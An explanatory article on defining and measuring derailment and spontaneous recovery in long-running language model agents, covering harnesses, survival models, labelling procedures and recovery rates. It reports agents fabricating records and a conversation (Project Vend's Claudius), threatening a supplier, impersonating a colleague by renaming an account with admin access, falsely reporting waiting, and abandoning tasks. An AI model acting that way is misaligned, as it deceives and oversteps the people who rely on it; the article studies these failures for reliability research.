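# Measuring spontaneous recovery from derailment in long-running language model agents

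## What it means for an agent to derail and to recover

A language model agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again, sometimes for thousands of steps. Agents make mistakes. Many waste only a step or two, but some lead the agent to stop useful work altogether and instead repeat itself, try to fix a problem that does not exist or decline to act. A period like this is called a derailment. Spontaneous recovery is the agent's return to coherent work on the task without outside information or help about the error. Both terms are hard to apply to a log of two thousand messages.

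*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) includes excerpts from one such log. In the benchmark, language models run a simulated vending-machine business. They order stock from suppliers by email, fill the machine, set prices, and pay a $2 daily fee. In one run, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash tried to fill the machine before its order had arrived, and the attempt failed. At message 245 of a possible 2,000, the model wrote that the business had failed and that it could no longer continue. Around message 970, its output included pleas for something to do, an offer to search for cat videos, and mentions of "existential dread". By message 1002, it had switched to a third-person story about itself, in which a listless agent checks its inbox. At message 1081, still in the story, it wrote that the date on an email it had seen before had caught its attention. The email was newer than the failed attempt,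 so the products had since arrived. The model then had the machine restocked and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson say that a human could have recovered from this kind of trouble by checking the inventory again later. The model took 836 messages to recover, including the automatic prompts it received.

### The loop underneath

A harness is the software around the model. At each turn, it assembles an input and passes it to the model. If the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the history and starts the next turn. The tools in Vending-Bench include email, web search and a check of the bank balance. A second model, called a sub-agent, does the physical jobs, such as stocking the machine. The model's context is the text available to it when it chooses its next action. In most Vending-Bench experiments, this was the last 30,000 tokens of history, where a token is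 a word or part of one. The model could use anything older only if it had saved it with a note-taking tool and looked it up. A run is one complete attempt at the task. In Vending-Bench, it ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay its fee for ten days in a row.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the loop compactly. Let *g* be the goal and τ≤t the record up to step *t*: the first observation, then the reasoning, action and resulting observation of every step so far. The agent draws its next action from a policy π:

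a(t+1) ~ π( · | g, τ≤t )

In Vending-Bench, the model receives only the most recent part of the record τ≤t. Two harnesses that truncate the record differently therefore give the same model two different policies.

De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, says a harness must have four parts: a loop, tools, context management, and some control that works even when the model does not follow instructions. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also gives the harness the job of specifying how an agent recovers from failures and when execution may stop. A test of "an agent" therefore tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts it, and "Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered" is shorthand for saying that the model and its harness recovered together.

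### Error, derailment and failure

An error is a wrong action, belief or state, whether or not it harms the task. Duan and colleagues describe a flight search in which the agent clicks the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and types "SEA" there. It notices the mistake one step later and reopens the airline's site three steps after that.

Errors of this sort are common in runs that end well, so counting errors alone would overstate how often agents fail. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the source of much of this vocabulary, defines an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and stresses that many errors never do. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found process errors in 36.9% of successful runs by agents that search the web and write up answers.

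A derailment is a stretch of a run in which the agent no longer makes progress towards its task because of an error. In an example from Duan and colleagues, a shopping agent has established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, yet it keeps switching between the two pages and learns nothing new. They classify the switching itself as an error. It seems more useful to separate the error, which is failing to act on evidence the agent already has, from the derailment, which is the switching that follows. The definition requires an error because an agent can be right to make no visible progress, as when it waits three days for a delivery.

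A run fails when it ends without the required result or causes damage that nobody can undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended with nothing copied. The renaming was an error and the 81 turns were a derailment, but the run failed only when it ended.

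The older literature defines failure more broadly. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the moment when delivered service departs from correct service. An outage follows, which a "service restoration" may end. By that definition, Gemini's idle stretch was a failure that the system later repaired. The stricter sense works better for studying recovery, because under the broader one every derailment is already a failure, and "recovered from failure" could refer to any of them.

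### What counts as help

Duan and colleagues define self-recovery as an agent resolving an error through its own later reasoning and actions, without additional external help. The agent doesn't have to show that it recognized the error, so the shopping agent would still count as recovering if it picked the right product and moved on without mentioning the loop. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In what the paper calls implicit recovery, the same agent continues from the bad state with no instruction to repair anything. In explicit recovery, a policy built for the purpose receives a description of the earlier state it should restore.

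Those extremes are easy to classify, but real runs contain many small nudges, and the term "external assistance" is too imprecise to show which of them count. A workable rule is to treat a recovery as aided if somebody or something outside the agent judged that this particular run was off course, and then told the agent or acted on that judgement.

The Gemini run depends on an automatic prompt. Whenever the model replied without using a tool, the harness sent "Continue on your mission by using your tools." The wording was the same whatever had gone wrong and contained nothing about deliveries or dates, so by the rule it is not help. But it did keep the run going. Vending-Bench runs on Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, and UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* page documents a setting that ends a run as soon as the model stops calling tools. Under that setting the Gemini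 run would have been over by message 245, and even a careful analyst would have recorded a failure. The prompt is also not enough to bring an agent back. In the same benchmark, a Claude 3.5 Sonnet run received it repeatedly after the model had declared its business closed, and the last reply, at message 1,076, was blank.

The wording of the fixed message can still affect whether a recovery counts as unaided. In another run, OpenAI's o3-mini typed its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them took effect. An instruction to continue "by using your tools" nearly names that error. It did not work, but if it had, the recovery would have been hard to call unaided. Inspect also lets a developer replace the fixed message with a function that composes one from the current state of the run. Such a message counts as help if the function looks for signs of trouble and mentions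 them.

Error messages from tools are harder to classify because they come from outside the model and carry information about an error. Recoveries that follow them should count as unaided, provided the tool would return the same message to any caller, because reading the results of its own actions is part of what an agent does, and a message such as "item not in inventory" concerns one request, not the whole run. A study should still report recoveries with and without such messages separately. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a persistent survival game, most agents eventually got past explicit errors, often after much trial and error, but struggled with long preparations and remembering details when no error signal prompted them. A pooled recovery rate would hide that difference and would vary with how much error feedback the tools gave. Inspect can grade a submitted answer and let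 the model try again if the answer is wrong. That second attempt is aided, because the grader has access to the task's success criteria.

Duan and colleagues count recovery through built-in retries or built-in reflection as the agent's own. Inspect, for instance, can resend a request when a content filter has blocked the model's output. The developer set that behaviour before the run began, and it would operate in any run. In *Sentry* (2026), a separate detector checks the agent's recent steps to determine whether the agent needs intervention. This is also automatic, but any recovery that follows is aided because the detector assesses the particular run and intervenes in it.

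Spontaneous recovery is hard to distinguish from assisted recovery when a harness schedules a reflection step and the same model criticises its own work. Avižienis and colleagues faced the same problem with repair crews. They say maintenance, unlike fault tolerance, involves an external agent, but concede that repair is fault tolerance if the system includes the people who do the repairing. A company that sells an agent with Sentry built in could fairly credit the recoveries to its product, but someone studying the bare agent could not credit them to the agent. Whether a recovery counts as spontaneous depends on the system's boundary, so researchers have to state where they drew it.

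A user's complaint counts as help, even when it seems to make the agent worse. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent nicknamed Claudius ran a real shop in the company's office. On 31 March 2025, it invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of a supplier. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another supplier. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to the company's security team. The agent then noticed that it was April Fools' Day and wrote notes of an invented meeting in which security explained its behavior as a prank. After that, it went back to normal work.

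Anthropic says it is not entirely clear how the agent recovered. The complaints may have contributed, or they may have prolonged the episode. The recovery was not spontaneous, because people had repeatedly told the agent what was wrong. The record shows only that the agent recovered after help, and showing that the help caused the recovery would require a comparison run without the complaints.

The least visible case is old text dropping out of the context. The agent receives no message, but the loss may remove the sentences that were keeping it off course, such as its own announcement that the business is dead. If the harness trims on a fixed schedule, as Vending-Bench does, the recovery is unaided by the rule above. If an operator sees the trouble and clears the history, that is a reset, and the recovery is aided. In both cases the log should record what was in the model's context at each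 step, because the full transcript will not show it. For example, Inspect's documentation notes that its compaction feature shortens the history given to the model but leaves the stored history whole. The published excerpts from the Gemini run do not show whether the despairing declaration in message 245 was still in the context at message 1081, and the two possibilities suggest quite different explanations of the recovery.

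These choices can affect results more than the differences between models that a study is meant to measure. Bang and colleagues report that recovery success rose more than tenfold when they moved from implicit to explicit recovery. Their explicit condition gives the agent much more help than a stray complaint would, but if a study mixed the two conditions, its results would depend mostly on the proportion of each.

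### What comes back

Even with the boundary settled, "the agent recovered" can refer to its behaviour, the environment it works in, or its progress on the task, and these may not recover together.

In Claudius's case, only the behaviour recovered. The agent stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running its shop, but its notes still described an invented meeting that it might later read as fact. Similarly, if the agent in the renamed-account run had started behaving correctly at turn 40 and written to the right colleague, the company directory would still have contained a false Alex Turner. Wang and colleagues make a related point about software remedies, which is that restoring the agent's own state to an earlier moment would not have undone the renaming.

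Looking at the screen is a poor check on the environment. Bang and colleagues give the example of a hidden configuration file that has changed while the screenshot looks identical. Their test is to act and see. Let s(t) be the bad state, *f*(s(t)) the state the agent reaches by its repairs, and s(t−d) the good state *d* steps earlier that it is trying to restore. If T gives the state that follows an action, the repair counts only if

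T( f(s(t)), a(t−d) ) = s(t−d+1)

To count as recovery, the action that originally followed the good state must lead to the same next state as before, and the visible screen must match. This strict standard is sensible where the agent can go back. It does not suit the vending business, where the agent cannot undo the days that have passed or the fees it has paid. A fairer test there is whether anything in the environment still obstructs the task. In Gemini's case nothing did. The stock had arrived by the time the model read the email properly, and the only remaining error was in what the model believed.

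Progress has to be measured from the environment's records. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but as Anthropic points out, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the vending run, the corresponding evidence is units sold. Those sales make the run a recovery, but not necessarily a success. Gemini 2.0 Flash's five runs ended with an average net worth of $338, down from $500 at the start. The model made the inference that saved the business while it was still narrating itself as a fictional character. Sensible prose returned later, and sales later still, so the date an analyst gives for the recovery depends on whether they look for the first correct belief, sensible prose or sales.

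## Why to measure recovery as well as failure

Most evaluations of agents report how often a run ends in success. The simplest theory of that number leaves no room for recovery. Suppose a task takes N steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the run. Then

success = p^N

At a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99, the probability of success falls below one half at 69 steps. An agent with that accuracy would complete the 2,000 messages of a Vending-Bench run about twice in a billion attempts. To have even odds of completing the run, it would need an error rate of about one in 2,900 messages.

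Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find H, the task length at which success has fallen to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With the success rate s at one half, raising per-step accuracy p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the task length H from 69 steps to 693. Because a gain of less than one percentage point per step allows a task ten times as long, they argue that tests on short tasks understate progress.

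The formula assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration, and their own experiment contradicts the first. They gave models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers and asked them to keep a running sum, looking up one word per turn. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs, which would have taken 69 turns at a constant 99% accuracy per turn.

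The second assumption matters more here. Under p^N, the flight-search agent that typed "SEA" into the address bar has failed, even though it was back on the airline's site four steps later. Sinha and colleagues' measure of task accuracy is equally strict, counting only runs without any mistake. That suits a study of how long a model can go without slipping, but it doesn't measure what an agent does after a slip.

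### Time horizons and half-lives

The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can manage comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. METR runs the agent several times on each task, scores each run as a pass or a fail, and fits a falling curve. If t is the human time, h the horizon and β a number that sets the steepness, the curve that METR (2026) describes is

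success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The horizon h resembles H with s set to one half, and Sinha and colleagues connect the two, but h is measured in human time and H in the agent's steps. They also treat errors differently. METR grades the result, so a run in which the agent makes a mistake and then recovers can still pass. A time horizon therefore includes the effect of recovery, but we can't tell from it how large that effect is.

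In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that those capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The trend seems more certain than the individual time horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

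Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a theory of why success falls with length. An agent, on this account, has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then halves with every further h of human time:

success = 2^(−t/h)

This is the same p^N model, with N counted in human minutes instead of steps, so the 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. The model predicts, for example, that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

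Ord has since given the theory up. The occasion was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, which Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, discusses. A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which one can write as

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, the hazard is constant and this is the half-life. With k below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The value of k makes a large difference to predicted success on tasks much longer or shorter than the agent's 50% horizon. On a task four times as long as the horizon, a constant hazard implies 6% success, while k = 0.6 implies 20%. On a task a quarter as long as the horizon, they imply 84% and 74%.

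The falling hazard comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, not from tracking the hazard within a run, so it doesn't show that agents that survive the first hours have learned to recover from trouble. A mixture of tasks that suit the agent and tasks it can't do would produce the same pattern, because the long tasks that suit the agent would keep the success rate up at long durations. There is good evidence of such a mixture. According to METR, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to its horizon, and failed every time on another third. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, six successes in six runs would occur on only one task in 64.

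The time a task takes a human is also a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2 and 30 human minutes, then climbs steadily. It is also unclear which curve best describes how success falls with task length. METR's curve and the Weibull predict held-out results about equally well in METR's comparison, but Ord notes that the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the value METR's curve gives. Pass/fail results at the end of runs cannot settle which curve is right, and they contain even less information about the errors made during the runs.

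### A model with a way back

Wang and colleagues add the missing piece with a model of three states. A run is clean when no error affects it, contaminated when one does, and failed when it is beyond saving. At each step a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run recovers with probability r, breaks down for good with probability b, and otherwise stays as it is. Writing C, X and F for the probabilities of the three states after n steps, the next step gives

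C(n+1) = (1 − q) · C(n) + r · X(n)

X(n+1) = q · C(n) + (1 − r − b) · X(n)

F(n+1) = F(n) + b · X(n)

Every run starts clean, so C(0) = 1. This example uses q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and b = 0.05; these rates and all later ones are invented for illustration. After one step, 97% of runs are clean and 3% are contaminated. After two, some contaminated runs have recovered, leaving 94.84% clean, 5.01% contaminated and 0.15% failed. Repeating the calculation gives survival, the share of runs that have not failed, at later steps. The table keeps q and b fixed and varies only the recovery rate.

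| Recovery rate r | Survival at 10 steps | Survival at 100 steps | Mean steps to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 11% | 53 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 31% | 87 |
| 0.10 | 96% | 44% | 120 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 64% | 220 |
| 0.50 | 98% | 77% | 387 |

The formula p^N gives about 5% at 100 steps for every row because it does not include r. In the three-state model, the first small increase in the chance of recovery raises survival the most, and further increases raise it by less.

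With r = 0.25, survival falls by a steady 0.46% per step after the first few steps. This constant hazard gives a half-life of about 150 steps. The imaginary agent recovers from five of every six errors, yet its survival curve still looks almost exactly like exponential decay. So even if agents did have half-lives, it would not follow that their errors were fatal.

The last column has a simple formula behind it. Each error ends in breakdown with probability b/(r + b), so the agent gets into trouble (r + b)/b times, on average, before a run fails. A clean stretch lasting 1/q steps on average comes before each of those errors. The contaminated stretches average 1/(r + b) steps each and add up to 1/b. Altogether,

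mean steps to failure = (r + b)/(qb) + 1/b

### Two agents with one failure rate

Two invented agents both have b = 0.05. Agent A makes an error on 3% of its clean steps (q = 0.03) and recovers at the rate r = 0.25. Agent B makes an error on only 0.5% of its clean steps (q = 0.005) but never recovers (r = 0). The formula gives 200 + 20 = 220 steps to failure for both.

A and B have nearly the same survival curve throughout. At 100 steps, 64% of A's runs and 67% of B's survive. At 500 steps, 10% and 9% do. An evaluator with a few hundred runs of each would have no good reason to call them different.

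Both agents then move to a less forgiving environment, where errors become irreversible twice as fast, so b rises to 0.10. Agent A now lasts about 127 steps on average, and Agent B lasts 210. A relied on correcting its errors before they became irreversible, and it now has much less time to do so. B never recovered from its errors, so its runs end only ten steps sooner on average. At 100 steps, survival is 45% for A and 64% for B.

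This kind of change is likely whenever an agent moves from testing to real use. A developer can reset a test database but can't unsend a message to a customer. In 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no action touched a shared or third-party system. Breakdown rates from such runs were measured where little can go permanently wrong, and a failure rate measured there would not show which agent will get worse in real use.

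### Is recovery already in the score?

Final success already includes recovery, since an agent that recovers finishes more of its tasks. A separate measure of recovery is therefore unnecessary for choosing between agents on the same tasks, under the same conditions, when only the result matters.

This also holds for A and B, up to a point. Suppose a task needs 100 steps in the clean state, not counting any steps the agent spends in trouble. At b = 0.05, both agents finish about 61% of the time, but A's successful runs contain two or three detours each and take about eight extra steps, while B's contain none. Eight extra steps matter little, but the Gemini agent in Vending-Bench needed 836 messages to get back to work, and a record of only success or failure would not count those messages. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Rubey and colleagues (2026) corrupted two random bits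 of a model's weights in 4,300 agent runs. The agents often recovered and completed the task, but at higher cost.

Success can also conceal damage, because an agent can take harmful actions before reaching a correct final state. One of the runs Wang and colleagues examined ended with the right answer after a purely procedural failure, and they had to exclude it from their statistics on failed runs. Trying to recover may itself cause harm. In UndoBench, a 2026 benchmark they cite, retrying an action after its acknowledgement had been lost duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. An agent that retried a payment this way could get past the obstacle but pay twice. Some successful runs also leave the original error in place.

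Failed runs can also contain recoveries that came before the fatal error. Wang and colleagues compared the point where they placed the start of the trouble with the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. Their point came later in 11 of 88 runs. They checked those runs by hand and found that in most of them the marked step was a real error, but the agents had repaired it and a different error later made the run fail. A score of zero for such a run is accurate, but it doesn't record the recovery.

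A benchmark made of short runs can rate two agents as equal even when one would fail much more often on longer tasks. In the table's first column of survival figures, which covers 10-step runs, an agent that never recovers survives in 95% of runs and one with r = 0.25 survives in 97%. Only a large experiment would detect that difference. At 100 steps, the figures are 11% and 64%. The gap is small at 10 steps because short runs end before most uncorrected errors cause failure.

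### Would it be cheaper to prevent errors?

Another objection accepts that recovery matters but holds that effort is better spent on making fewer errors. This has merit, since preventing an error avoids both the detour and the cleanup. The growth of H with p shows how much small gains in accuracy can help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues completed a million-step task by breaking it into small pieces, checking for errors locally and taking votes. That approach requires a task that divides into checkable pieces. The vending agent's trouble began with a wrong belief about a delivery, which is harder to catch by voting on small steps.

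The three-state model allows a rough comparison of the two strategies. Halving the error rate q takes either invented agent from 220 steps to 420. To get the same result from recovery alone, r would have to rise from 0.25 to 0.55 for A, which sounds hard, but only from 0 to 0.05 for B. If the cost of improvement were roughly proportional to those changes, a developer should work on reducing A's errors and improving B's recovery. The developer can't know which agent is which without measuring recovery, so the objection is about where to spend money after the measurement.

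Reporting recovery alone can be misleading. Agent A recovers from 83% of its errors and B from none, so ranking them by recovery rate would favor A, which does worse in the harsher environment. An agent can even raise its recovery rate by making additional trivial errors. The recovery rate means little without the error rate and, preferably, some account of how long the agent has before an error becomes permanent.

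### Rates that depend on history

The model's weak point is that q, r and b stay fixed. This implies that an agent that has just recovered is no more likely to derail than one that never has, and that an agent that derailed 80 steps ago is as likely to recover at the next step as one that has just derailed. Neither seems true of real agents. Wang and colleagues present their parameters as illustrative and say that the real question is how the history of a run affects its risk.

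When SWE-agent, a coding agent, ran on GPT-4, its attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but after one failed edit the figure was 57.2%. The drop might mean that a failed edit makes the agent more likely to fail again, or it might equally mean that difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time and every time after. Experiments that plant errors in the history avoid this ambiguity. In one, Sinha and colleagues found that some models make more mistakes when their context contains earlier ones, an effect called self-conditioning.

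Even if q never changes, a forecast can be wrong when the chance of recovery depends on how long ago the error occurred. Suppose agent A, with b back at 0.05, has its usual chance of recovery for the first five steps after an error and none after that. The share of errors from which it recovers falls from 83% to 69%, and its mean time in the clean state before failure from 200 steps to about 109. An analyst who watched only the first five steps of each derailment would correctly measure r = 0.25 but predict that the agent would last nearly twice as long as it does.

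## Labelling and counting recoveries in recorded runs

To estimate q, r and b for a real agent, somebody has to read its recorded runs, mark where each error begins and decide which errors the agent overcame. Duan and colleagues did this for ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 runs in which they found 1,403 errors. In 986 of the runs, an agent operates a desktop computer to do tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, such as editing spreadsheets and moving data between applications. In the other 273, the web agent SeeAct, running on GPT-5, carries out tasks on websites.

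### The labelling procedure in ReInBench

An error can have an onset, a recognition point and a recovery point, and the flight search described earlier has all three. The onset is the first step at which the error appears in the record. In the flight search, this is step 3, when the agent selected the wrong field, not step 4, when it typed there. The recognition point is the first step at which the agent acknowledges the error or clearly tries to correct it, which is step 5 in this run. The recovery point is step 8, when the agent reopened the airline's site.

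To place the recovery point, the annotator needs a recovery criterion for each error, which is a written description of the observable state that would show that the error, or the obstruction it caused, is gone. For the flight search, the criterion might be "the airline's site is open again and the search can go on". An agent can meet a criterion by undoing the mistake or by finding another route that works. The recovery point is the earliest step whose recorded state meets the criterion. If no step does, the error counts as not recovered within the run.

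A written criterion lets a second reader check the label by disputing either the criterion or the claim that step 8 meets it. The safeguard would be stronger if annotators had to write the criterion before reading the rest of the run. Duan and colleagues describe no such requirement, and an annotator who already knows what the agent achieved may choose a criterion to match.

The last rule covers recurring errors. Failed attempts to repair an error count as part of that error, but if the same error returns after a recovery, it counts as a new one. An agent that mistypes a file path four times and then gets it right has made one error and recovered once. If it mistypes the path again later, that is a second error. The rule keeps one persistent error from dominating the count, but an agent that keeps making and fixing the same mistake is counted as recovering each time.

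Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, first annotated the runs separately under shared guidelines. Automatic checks then tested for impossible values, such as step numbers outside the run, and a model reviewed the evidence behind each label. Three researchers (two doctoral students and a master's student) verified every label. Where the two models disagreed, the researchers reviewed the whole run and relabelled it together until they agreed.

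This is careful work, but the researchers could see the models' labels and explanations while judging them, which tends to bias a reader towards agreement. A bigger worry is that an error both models missed would leave no label to verify and no disagreement to investigate, so the researchers would find it only if they returned to the same run for another reason.

Duan and colleagues also don't report how often the three researchers agreed before discussion. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does report agreement, for labels on failed runs of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people checked each draft. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, though working from the same draft may have raised it. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues,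 2026), two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. Kappa was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step the first mistake was. These results suggest that people can label errors fairly consistently, but a difference of a few points between two agents' scores could easily come from the labelling.

An agent can recover from an error without visibly recognising it, by carrying on with the task in a way that removes the error, as the shopping agent could. In ReInBench, 172 of the 725 errors that ended in recovery had no recognition point. Duan and colleagues counted these as recoveries, which gives an overall recovery rate of 51.7%. Requiring visible recognition would have lowered the rate to 39.4%.

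### Rates, times and finished tasks

Agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks (54.8%) and from 66 of 201 in web tasks (32.8%). This gap is weak evidence that recovery is harder on the web, because the two groups also differ in model, harness and task. Desktop runs also come with screenshots, while web runs have only the agent's outputs, feedback on its actions and some data about the page element it selected. A repair in a web run could therefore be missed if it left no trace in that feedback.

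The desktop runs allow a fairer comparison because three models attempted largely the same tasks. The last column below, calculated from the counts, gives the number of errors per run that the agent did not recover from.

| Model | Runs | Errors | Recoveries | Recovery rate | Unrecovered errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 268 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 226 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
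| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 165 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest recovery rate, but Kimi K2.5 leaves slightly fewer errors unrepaired because it makes fewer errors. On tasks where all three models made errors, the recovery rates are 64.4% for Sonnet 4.5, 52.7% for Kimi and 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Sonnet 4.5 still leads the older Claude model. Kimi's rate on these tasks is eight points lower than its rate across all its tasks, perhaps because tasks on which every model makes errors are harder to recover on.

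The table omits runs that Duan and colleagues excluded after checking the annotations for completeness and consistency. They excluded 56 of the 360 Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs, 21 Sonnet 4.5 runs and 13 Kimi runs. Runs full of tangled errors are probably the hardest to annotate, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true rate may be lower still.

Most recoveries are quick. The median time from onset to recovery is two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, though the longest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps respectively. These figures cover only errors that ended in recovery, so they don't show that an agent typically recovers within two steps of an error. Agents recovered from 659 desktop errors, and half of all desktop errors is 601, so the time by which half had ended in recovery is longer than about nine-tenths of the recovery times. No such time exists for web errors, because two-thirds of them never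 ended in recovery.

Duan and colleagues also compared recovery with the final result in the 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

Runs with partial recovery probably contained more errors than runs with no recovery, because a run needs at least two errors to show partial recovery but only one to show none. The comparison may therefore make partial recovery look less useful than it is. The gap between 60% and 20% also does not measure what recovery contributes, since an easy task makes both recovery and completion more likely. In a fifth of the runs where no error ended in recovery, the agent still completed the task, so some of those errors must have been harmless or have ended in a way the annotators could not see.

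### Other definitions, other rates

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), a paper on training agents to recover, reports much lower figures. Li and Cai first measured recovery in ordinary runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on two benchmarks of tool use over many turns. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Terra, listed every step that contained a clear error and decided whether a later step corrected it. The agent corrected 18.74% of its erroneous steps, and it corrected all of them in 14.19% of the runs that had at least one.

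The unit of counting alone can greatly change the measured recovery rate. Suppose an agent makes a typing error, which it fixes at the next step, and also tries a wrong file path nine times without ever fixing it. Under the ReInBench rules, it has made two errors and recovered from one, a rate of 50%. Counted by step, it has made ten errors and corrected one, a rate of 10%. Counted by run, it has failed to recover, a rate of 0%.

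Li and Cai's results show the same effect in real data. The agent corrected nearly the same share of its erroneous steps in the function-calling benchmark BFCL-v3 (19.18%) as in τ²-Bench (17.48%), where it deals with a simulated customer. But the share of runs with every error corrected was 17.95% in BFCL-v3 and only 3.37% in τ²-Bench. Errors made up 16.27% of steps in BFCL-v3 and 28.74% in τ²-Bench, and the more errors a run contains, the less likely the agent is to correct them all.

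Their standard of recovery is also stricter. The judge's instructions are to be conservative and to count a recovery only if a later step takes remedial action and the record contains evidence that the error or its effects are gone. Some of the 172 recoveries without visible recognition in ReInBench would not meet this standard.

In *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) count an error as recovered if, within the next ten decisions, the agent either completes the task or makes renewed progress in two consecutive steps. They turned missions from the video game Grand Theft Auto V into 150 tasks, had six models attempt each one, and marked only the first error in each of the 900 runs. They could locate and classify 565 such errors. In one recovery, GPT-6 Astra steered too hard and drove onto the verge, then used shorter steering inputs to bring the car back into its lane.

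By this definition, agents recovered from 179 of the 565 errors, or 31.7%, but the rate varied widely across the six models. GPT-6 Astra recovered from 65.7% of its errors and GPT-6.1 Sol from 49.3%, while the other four ranged from 21.6% to 25.6%. The rules of the game also affect the rate, because some errors leave no time to recover. In the single-target shooting tasks, for example, the agent has one shot, and a miss ends the run.

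A ten-decision limit would count most of the recoveries in ReInBench, because they are quick, but it would count Gemini's recovery after an 836-message detour in the vending business as a failure. Studies of long runs need a much longer limit or, better, should report the recovery rate at several limits.

Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if the agent makes a mistake and still solves the task, so they don't need to mark a recovery point. In their study of 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science, 30.5% of the runs with a mistake recovered. The definition is easy to apply because it requires only the first mistake and the final result. But the ReInBench figures suggest that it can be a poor guide to what happened to individual errors. It would exclude the 40% of fully recovered runs in which the agent did not finish the task, and include the 20.6% of unrecovered runs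 in which it did.

| Study | Unit | What counts as recovery | Time limit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Every error | The recorded state meets a written criterion | End of run | 54.8% desktop, 32.8% web |
| Li and Cai | Every erroneous step | A later remedial step works | End of run | 18.74% |
| Li and Cai | Every run with errors | The agent corrects all its errors | End of run | 14.19% |
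| Chen and colleagues | First error in each run | Task completion or two steps of renewed progress | Ten decisions | 31.7% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Every run with a mistake | The agent solves the task | End of run | 30.5% |

Three of these rates, 32.8%, 31.7% and 30.5%, are similar by coincidence. They measure different things in different agents.

The studies all count an error as not recovered if the run stops before the agent has recovered, however little time the agent had. An error made on the last step before a limit therefore counts the same as one the agent tried to fix for eighty steps without success. This rule lowers every recovery rate in the table by an amount that depends on how often runs stop early. Chen and colleagues also count an error as not recovered when the visual evidence is inconclusive.

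### Mean time to recovery

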